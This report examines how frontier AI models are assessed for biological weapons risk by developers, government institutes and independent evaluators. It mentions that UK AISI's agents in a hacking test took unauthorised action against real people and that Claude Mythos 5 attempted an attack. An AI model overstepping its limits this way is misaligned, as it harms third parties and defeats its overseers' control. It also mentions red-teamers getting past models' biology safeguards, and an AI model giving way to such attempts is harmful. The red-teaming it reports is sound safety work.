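# Who should assess frontier AI models for biological weapons risk: developers, governments or independent evaluators?

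## How a model is assessed for biological weapons risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before a company releases one, it usually tests whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Much of biology is dual-use, so a model that can guide a student through a difficult laboratory procedure may give the same help to someone who wants to start an outbreak. A biological weapons assessment judges whether a model raises that risk. It starts with an outline of a possible attacker and ends with the decision on whether to release the model.

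Developers do most of this work. Two government bodies also test frontier models: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISSI, a US Commerce Department body called CAISI from 2025 until autumn 2026. Independent evaluators, which belong to neither the developer nor the government, test them too. People disagree about which of these groups should run the tests, see the results and have the power to act on them. Much of the disagreement is about incentives. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, pointed out that AI companies have a reason to test or report too little, since a bad result brings extra safety work. They also explained why companies still do the testing: outside testers may not get the newest models before release, and testing in-house is simpler.

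### From threat scenario to published report

An assessment starts with a threat scenario, which sets out who the attacker is, what they already know and can obtain, and how much harm an attack must cause to count. The choice of tests depends on the scenario. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a state, which already has trained scientists and would ask a model detailed questions, with a small extremist cell, which would gain most from help with the basics.

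Developers usually write the scenario themselves, often with hired specialists. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon and the contractor Nemesys Insights defined their chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) scenarios. For biology, the attacker has passed at least one relevant college course but has not finished a degree in the field, and every attack aims to cause at least 100 casualties. Few developers are this specific. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), assumptions about the attacker are routinely implicit or inconsistent.

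The tests come next, and the developer runs most of them. It then compares the results with a capability threshold, a preset level of dangerous ability at which it has promised stronger safeguards. The developer usually sets the threshold itself in its safety framework, its published policy on thresholds, tests and safeguards. The comparison rarely shows clearly whether a model has crossed the threshold. When the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not shown that the model was dangerous, but it switched on stronger safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

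Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals, filters and account bans. Developers test them by having people try to get past them, and some pay outsiders who find a weakness. This testing is much less useful for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copy.

The developer also decides whether to release the model. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards later or cut off access, but it cannot take back parameters it has published. Developers usually publish a system card with the release, which describes the model and its safety test results. California and the European Union now require some disclosure, but governments have so far mostly asked for transparency and left the technical measures to the companies. Developers leave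 out some details on purpose because a full account of a model's dangerous abilities may be an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm. Outsiders therefore have to accept much of what developers report without being able to check it.

### Kinds of test

Knowledge benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer can grade, are the easiest tests to repeat. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built one of the most demanding, the Virology Capabilities Test. Its questions concern problems that come up in virology experiments, often include images, and are meant to be hard to answer with a web search. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, recounts that OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of the experts by early 2025.

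A low score on a hard benchmark is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because answering questions about laboratory work is very different from doing it. High scores are now normal. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the US research institute RAND found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which in theory matter more for real-world risk. Average scores can also hide danger. Ackerman and colleagues give the example of a model that fails three-quarters of the questions, but whose correct answers together form fairly complete instructions for one step of an attack. Specialists are needed to write good questions, but once the questions exist, an assessor needs little more than access to the model.

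In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. They can ask follow-up questions, try other approaches and judge whether an answer would work. This can show that the model gave dangerous help at least once, but without a comparison group the specialists cannot tell how much more it would help an attacker than a search engine would. They need to understand weapons as well as biology, and some observers think they should hold security clearances because some of the relevant knowledge is classified. They also need a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Otherwise, if the model gives little help, the reason may be its safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

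Agent tasks test a model that uses software tools and carries out several steps by itself. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven large language model (LLM) agents on choosing and operating specialised biology software. The agents managed the first interactions with the software, which could lower the expertise an attacker needs. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports that agents beat the median expert on tasks including DNA-fragment design and laboratory automation. For agent tasks, the assessor needs human scores on the same tasks and engineers who can connect the model to the right tools.

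None of these tests measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. Assessors measure uplift by running a trial that compares people who have the model with a control group that does not. Results vary greatly by task. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet only (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Models working alone often did better still, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities. Gupta and colleagues, who had participants write chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans, confirmed material uplift only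 in the radiological domain.

### RAND's study of attack planning

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early attempt by RAND to combine red-teaming with a control group. Researchers in cells of three played malicious groups planning an attack. Twelve cells worked on four scenarios. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, and two had the internet plus one of two language models from summer 2023. Each cell had seven weeks, and each member could work at most 80 hours.

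Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the written plans from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan that scored 9 on one and 1 on the other would get a 3, compared with 5 under an ordinary average. The eight plans made with a model averaged 3.30, and the four made without one averaged 3.52. The p-value for the difference was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan reached the "satisfactory" range. The researchers concluded that the models available at the time were not capable of planning a biological attack.

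Twelve plans is a very small sample, and a cell's members seem to have mattered more than whether it had a model. An additional cell of people skilled at getting round refusals wrote the highest-scoring plan, but according to the records, this was because of its reading of published research, not the model. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. The study therefore provides little evidence of what the same models could have done without refusals. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating the result as conclusive.

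Researchers at RAND have since reached quite different conclusions about newer models. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) held dialogues with three models from 2024 and judged that these could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. They based this on expert judgement of the models' answers, without a control group or a laboratory test with novices. RAND's 2026 reports draw more cautious conclusions, but the gains on difficult benchmarks and the agents' first successes with biology software both make the 2024 conclusion a poor guide to current models.

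### The Active Site laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested novices in a laboratory rather than on paper planning. The research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, they worked without a teacher on five tasks that together simulate making a virus, using low-risk materials. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous exchanges. The scientists who graded the results did not know who had used a model.

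The main measure was success at all three core tasks. Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%; p = 0.759). The researchers had planned for success rates of roughly 40% with models and 19% without. They later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The team notes in Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could swing such a result.

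People with access to the models appeared to make more partial progress. They did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the control group (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. These data best fit a modest benefit, though no benefit is also possible and a large one is unlikely.

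One explanation for why the models did not help more is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by doing and find hard to put into words. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on it as a protection. The trial's records partly support this argument. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of a task in which participants first had to choose materials, a problem they could solve at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them, about 21%, finished the task, which made hands-on skill look like the obstacle. The laboratory notebooks showed that just 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate for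 the hands-on work may have been as high as 41%. The models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat with current models could well find more uplift.

The trial is slow to repeat. According to METR, one of whose researchers helped run it, it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it ran, and companies typically have only days or a few weeks between the end of training and release. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. This works only if a company can still tighten safeguards after release, so it does not help with open-weight models. The results would have some bearing on estimates of real risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict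 Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### A worked example: one result, two reports

In a hypothetical trial, twenty people attempt a task with a model and twenty without it. Five succeed with the model and two without it, so the success rates are 25% and 10%, and the first is 2.5 times the second.

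Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the model made no difference. With the total fixed at seven successes, chance alone would put exactly five in the model group 15.8% of the time, six 4.2% and all seven 0.4%, or 20.4% in total. Counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles that to a p-value of about 0.41. Hong and colleagues used the one-sided version, which would give 0.20 here. Both values are above 0.05, the usual cut-off for significance.

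From these results, one assessor can correctly report "no significant uplift" and another can correctly report that the model more than doubled the success rate. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.5 to 11, so the data are about as consistent with a model that halves the success rate as with one that multiplies it by 11. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the p-value would be below 0.001.

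How the result affects the release depends on the decision rule. Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter. Under that rule, the invented model stays below the threshold, and a developer that runs small trials will easily stay below it too. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic instead reasoned that stronger safeguards should apply if the tests cannot rule the danger out. By that reasoning, a result of five against two would be enough to trigger them.

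The assessor also chooses what to compare the model with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial, without laboratory work, that compared Beam with Kimi K3, an existing model. Reflection says the study was not statistically significant. Even a large trial of this design would show only what Beam adds when Kimi K3 is already available, and a comparison with the internet alone could give a very different result.

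### Four points of comparison

Since so much rests on the assessor's choices, it helps to compare assessors on the same points: expertise, access, independence and power to act.

The expertise needed includes biology, knowledge of weapons (some of it classified), skill at getting the best performance out of a model, and the ability to run a trial. METR found that finding good staff, especially for operations, was a bigger obstacle than money.

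Access covers what the assessor can use and see, and how long they have. It could include the model before release, a version without refusals or the developer's own results. RAND's teams in 2023 had seven weeks, internet access and a model that repeatedly refused their requests.

An assessment's independence is a matter of degree and depends on who funds it, who chooses the tests and who can withhold the findings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the Active Site trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

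Power to act is the ability to delay a release, require stronger safeguards or at least tell the public after a bad result. A developer can hold back its own model, but an outside assessor can usually only advise the developer and publish its findings where its agreement allows.

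## Assessment by the developers themselves

A recent assessment by Anthropic shows how a developer chooses its tests and weighs their results.

### Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic published the system card for a model that it offers in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, the company compares the model with two capability thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons:

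- **CB-1** concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and to use it.
- **CB-2** concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists that such a project would otherwise need.

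Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had reached the CB-1 threshold, so it assumed the model had, as it had done for earlier models. That left the question of whether the model had reached CB-2. Five sets of automated tests were relevant to the two thresholds, and for each set Anthropic had defined at least one score it would consider notable.

| Automated test | Threshold | Notable score | Mythos 5.1 |
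|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | CB-1 | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Test involving DNA-order screening | CB-1 | All criteria met for 10 of 10 targets | 1 of 10 |
| RNA sequence prediction and design | CB-2 | 75th percentile of human participants; a second, higher mark was the best participant | First mark exceeded |
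| Prediction of whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | CB-2 | Score of a specialised protein model | Exceeded |

The RNA task has the best human comparison. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given it to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts, and its prediction scores were above the 90th percentile of the participants. One attempt beat the best participant, but the second mark required the average of all eight to do so.

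The results of the human-run exercises were less impressive. Specialists developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). No expert has yet given any model a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0.

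Frontier Design Group, an outside contractor, ran a harmless version of these exercises. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the contractor that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. This result counts against Anthropic's later conclusion that its model cannot replace scarce experts, although there were only five teams and the specialists were not world-leading.

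Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, because the model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misrepresented published findings and misjudged how much detail a laboratory plan needs. The experts' impressions therefore outweighed the automated scores, which Anthropic calls necessary but not sufficient. As a precaution, Anthropic kept the wider biology safeguards it had introduced for the previous model, Mythos 5.

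The testers mostly used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic supplied for the expert exercises and the CB-1 tests. This version had no trained refusals but still refused occasionally. Anthropic suspects that the four weaknesses were worse in this version than in the finished model, and says that this modestly reduces its confidence in the result.

Three outside organisations, SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, helped to develop the virology tasks, and a fourth, Dyno, graded the RNA task, but Anthropic drew the conclusion from their work. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but calls the lack of any third-party biological assessment "highly concerning". Anthropic did bring in METR, but to examine the model's ability to do AI research.

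Anthropic kept the two forms and the vetting for the next version, in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the main biology results from the new system card. Most participants in two 16-hour planning exercises said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had assessed in September. Yet no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again decided the model had not crossed CB-2.

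### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's safety framework also has two levels for biology. In the April 2025 version, a model is "High" if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats, and "Critical" if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card, from July 2025, records a decision much like Anthropic's on CB-1. OpenAI treated the product as High and switched on the matching safeguards without definitive evidence that this was necessary.

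A company may still release a model that reaches the top level of its framework. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced that the model was its first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. A threshold in these frameworks mainly determines which safeguards a company must apply, and the company also judges whether those safeguards are good enough.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets a lower alert level to give early warning. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

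Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that automatically graded benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic described ten tests for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI described four for its o3 and o4-mini models. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was less comprehensive than either of theirs.

Uplift trials were rarer. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of seven developers to have run one. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, either with only basic internet resources or with Claude as well, and Deloitte graded the plans. Ho and Berg also mention a trial that Meta ran on its earlier Llama 3 model, and this too was an exercise on paper.

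### What only a developer can do

A developer can test versions of a model throughout training and notice a dangerous ability as it emerges, whereas outsiders usually see the model for a short time near the end of its development. The developer can also make a version that doesn't refuse requests whenever it needs one, and it has months of experience with how its staff use the model.

This continuity matters more as releases speed up. Anthropic published three system cards for leading models in the ten weeks from 1 September to 9 November 2026. For the second, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company could build on its assessment of Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier, because the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the biology tests and shared several of its disqualifying weaknesses. An outside team starting from scratch each time would struggle to keep up.

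A developer can also change its safeguards within days, in either direction. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened Fable 5's filters so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The filters had been stopping too much harmless work. Anthropic continued to bar dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology. The change probably helped many biologists, but it also shows how much discretion Anthropic has, since it earns money from those users and decided for itself how much risk to accept.

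Developers can see how customers use their models, and this is their most distinctive source of evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases of worrying biological research with Claude. No test before release could have supplied this information, because it concerns what real people tried to do. A company can use it to judge which threat scenarios are realistic and which accounts to ban. However, outsiders cannot tell how many similar cases the company missed or chose not to report. Monitoring also works only while the model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer of an open-weight model loses most of this evidence at release.

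### Conflict of interest

Companies have an incentive to test or report too little, but there is little public evidence that any has falsified a biological test, and some have made decisions against their commercial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both applied stronger safeguards without proof that they were needed. Ho and Berg judged that Anthropic was largely justified in doing so for Claude Opus 4.

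The more realistic worry is that a company will resolve the many doubtful points in its own favour. The LessWrong review estimates that the human participants in the RNA task had two to ten times the resources Anthropic gave the model. Models tend to do better on hard tasks with a larger computing budget, so the scores may understate what Mythos 5.1 can do. The review also points out that the CB-2 decision may have rested on fewer than ten experts. Anthropic concedes that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone, even for experienced researchers, which is a reason to give the model more time and more testers.

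Outside evaluators do not remove a developer's conflict of interest if the developer controls what they publish. METR (2026) discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's tests on Mythos 5.2, although METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text. METR was not paid for this work, which removes one source of pressure.

### Worn-out tests and unexplained conclusions

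In mid-2025 Ho and Berg found that models had nearly reached the maximum score on two of the three most common public sets of biology questions. The third, the Virology Capabilities Test, now has a similar problem. Anthropic's three most recent models at the time of the Mythos 5.1 card scored between 0.55 and 0.59, more than twice the expert average. When Anthropic updated its software for running the test, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider such differences meaningful. It also plans to drop the DNA screening test because it doubts that a good score means a design would work.

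As the automated tests become less informative, assessments depend more on expert judgement, which readers cannot easily check. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower of Anthropic's two marks for the RNA task and the only mark for the virus-shell task, yet Anthropic judged it to be below the CB-2 threshold. The company had described both tests as early indicators that could not settle the matter alone, but this leaves unclear what would settle it. Mowshowitz agrees with the same decision for Mythos 5.2 but complains that Anthropic has not said what higher score would have changed its decision. He also doubts that a method based on small steps from one model to the next would catch a sudden jump in advance.

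Even a numerical threshold can be hard to interpret. For the Claude Opus 4 uplift trial, Anthropic defined significant additional risk as a fivefold improvement on the score of people who had only the internet to help them. Ho and Berg noticed that this baseline was 25%, so the threshold would be 125%. Such a threshold makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores.

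### Thresholds that companies can rewrite

Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 in 2026. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the April version, defines it as the ability to significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, produce weapons with effects far beyond those of COVID-19. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to its policy. By September, the test was whether the model could substitute for a world-leading specialist.

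The difference matters for Mythos 5. Between those two dates, Anthropic called its CB-2 decision for the model "much less clear" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. That comes close to meeting the April definition, provided the resulting weapon could be destructive enough. The September definition requires the model to take the expert's place, so significant help is not enough.

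The new wording is stricter in one respect. It drops the comparison with COVID-19, so help with a less destructive weapon could now count. The April summary also interprets the old threshold as requiring performance at the level of a world-leading expert, so Anthropic may largely have written down a standard it was already using. The safeguards on Mythos 5 and its successors became wider. Still, Anthropic drafted and adopted the new threshold, then applied it to its own models.

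OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change and judges that overall risk will not meaningfully increase.

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks quantified how much risk the company would tolerate or specified a level of AI ability at which it would pause development. The scores cover written policies on all catastrophic risks, so the quality of a company's biology testing could be higher or lower than its score.

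### The reporting disputes of 2025

Some developers published their results late or not at all. In March 2025, Google gave the public access to a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that it called experimental, and it released a model card about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, which researchers at rival companies publicly criticized, and published one in August. Meta reported biological tests for Llama 4, but Ho and Berg found them less comprehensive than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The difference mattered more because Llama 4 was an open-weight model. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no sign that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had published anything about biological testing.

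Reporting improved later that year. Google published a model card and a separate safety framework report with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and xAI issued cards for later versions of Grok 4. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, which they had previously only promised to do.

### How much to publish

Besides avoiding the information hazard, developers can keep test questions private to prevent later models from being trained on the answers, which could spoil the test.

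Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the tests. Ho and Berg doubt that information hazards explain every omission. Companies have left out details that would be of little use to an attacker, including the range of possible scores, the qualifications of their red-teamers and how hard they tried to get the model to perform well.

In August 2025, Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard that builds on this distinction. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and the first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers who follow it explain what a test measures and why that matters for a threat, how the test was built and graded, which version of the model was tested, how people scored on the same test, and how the result affected the company's conclusion. They can report most of this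 without publishing dangerous questions, and a three-page template keeps the extra work small.

The Mythos 5.1 card already contains much of the information listed in STREAM, a voluntary reporting standard, including notable scores, human baselines and the versions tested. It does not state what evidence would have led Anthropic to the opposite conclusion on CB-2, which is also on STREAM's list. Even with better reporting, readers cannot tell from the report alone whether a company ran the right tests or described them truthfully. Some details are too dangerous to publish, so readers still need someone they trust to have seen the unredacted version.

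### Shared industry guidance

The Frontier Model Forum tries to make the companies' methods more alike. It has published a preliminary taxonomy of biological safety tests, which gives developers common terms for what they measure, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A company can therefore learn from a competitor's discovery before it is safe to make public. But the Forum is funded by its members, and it cannot make them run a test or delay a release.

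In March 2024, more than 90 scientists who design proteins with AI tried another form of self-governance by signing voluntary commitments. One was to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. This screening takes place at the point where a digital design becomes physical material, and it does not depend on any developer's assessment of its own model.

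## Testing by government bodies

A government body is an obvious candidate to check the findings that developers cannot safely publish. It earns nothing from a model's release, its staff can read classified intelligence about attackers and weapons, and it may have secure laboratories where they can test whether a model's advice works.

Work on nuclear weapons shows that a government can share its expertise without revealing secrets. The US National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear technology is worrying, and in August 2025 Anthropic described a filter based on it. The company did not have to see the classified material behind the list. The same approach would be harder in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge is in open journals and a suspicious question can look like an ordinary medical one.

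### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI, which opened in 2023, depends on companies' consent to test their models. *Our 2025 year in review*, by its director (Beaumont, 2025), reports that it had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. The UK government has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute, and Google DeepMind has a research partnership with it. Companies that consent can give the institute deep access. In 2025, for tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards, the company provided unreleased prototypes and versions of its models with protections removed.

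UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, pools results for models released between 2022 and October 2025. The biology tests include private sets of open-ended questions, some about experiments that went wrong. The institute gave the same questions to people with doctorates or equivalent experience.

| Test | Expert score | Best models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | 38% | Up to 60% higher, or about 61% |
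| Biology troubleshooting questions | 44% | Almost 90% higher, or about 83% |
| Troubleshooting from images, three tasks | 42%, 48% and 64% | First beat the experts in mid-2025 |

Agent tasks were harder for the models. They could find DNA sequences in online databases but still struggled to design a complete plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering.

The institute also has models write step-by-step laboratory plans. Two AI graders score each plan out of 10, and a score below 5 means an essential part is missing. Staff then had some of the plans tried in a laboratory to check whether the scores were valid. Few assessors run such trials, which address the kind of doubt that led Anthropic to give up on its DNA-order test.

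In the institute's most striking result, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology procedure, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that success was 4.7 times as likely. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% of the model group would have, making success 2.7 times as likely. If 50% of the internet group had succeeded, 82% of the model group would have. The institute published neither the success rates nor the number of participants, so readers can't calculate the actual increase.

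Even the low end of the interval is a large effect, and it is consistent with the gains that Zhang, Knight and colleagues found on computer-based tasks. But the participants only had to write a plan, and models did not significantly raise novices' success in Active Site's laboratory trial. UK AISI says that in its internal studies novices with a model have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The most determined participants may have been both heavier users of the model and more likely to succeed anyway, so this is weak evidence that the model caused their success.

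The institute has also got past the safeguards of every system it has tested, though doing so now takes more effort, at least for the best-defended models. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get past the biological safeguards rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. These tests measure how often the model complied, and its answers could still be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

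### What the UK institute keeps private

The 2025 report does not name the models behind its biology results, and it withholds details of high-risk tasks. The companies learn more than the report's readers do. Beaumont says biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of weaknesses, which the developers could then fix. The institute also briefs national security officials and runs exercises with them.

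It also assesses models against the companies' own capability thresholds, but the report omits those results. They would be especially useful to outsiders because they could show whether a company had resolved a doubtful case in its own favour.

AISI has continued to publish on biology, mostly about methods and safeguards. In October 2026 it published two studies. One tested whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from published papers. If they can, restricting access to the originals would be less effective. The other found that removing dangerous data before training was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, though further training might undo it. AISI's 2026 posts about named models, including Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, covered hacking or the models' behaviour.

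Government testing can cause harm. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted an attack, and it tightened the security of its tests. The test did not involve biology, but a government body that holds models that do not refuse requests and a private collection of dangerous questions needs strong security.

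UK AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model or delay a release. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models. In November 2024, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would make AI companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The government had not introduced the bill by the end of 2025.

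### CAISSI

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, it and the UK institute jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both assessments covered biology, and both institutes published results that named the models.

The second Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. No law of its own protects it, but a House draft described in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* would have written the center into law.

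*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, describes a troubled organisation. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. In April it lost a new director within days, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also its acting director. The center has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

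Cost alone would rule out some kinds of biological testing for CAISSI. Repeating the $1.9 million Active Site trial would use almost a fifth of its annual budget, and running two such trials a year would use 38%. The UK institute could run two for less than 5% of its budget.

Critics of the reporting arrangement fear that officials could change or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. That hope is reasonable, because the center is small and its findings matter only if someone with power reads them. But because the arrangement is informal, outsiders cannot tell whether a finding changed on its way to the White House, and the end of public reports adds to the problem.

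### The national laboratories

The US Department of Energy's national laboratories have biologists, security clearances and places to run experiments, which CAISI lacks. In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a project to measure how well GPT-4o could help people with laboratory work, including through its voice and vision features. A model that can watch an experiment and comment on it might pass on some of the tacit knowledge that text leaves out.

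The laboratories join such projects by agreement with a developer, so they have no more power over a release than CAISI does. They also answer to a cabinet department, which leaves them open to some of the same political pressure.

### The Seoul commitments and the international network

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies voluntarily committed to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for severe risks. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to consider outside evaluations, including by their home governments, where appropriate. The commitments helped to make safety frameworks common, but the companies decide when a government's view is relevant.

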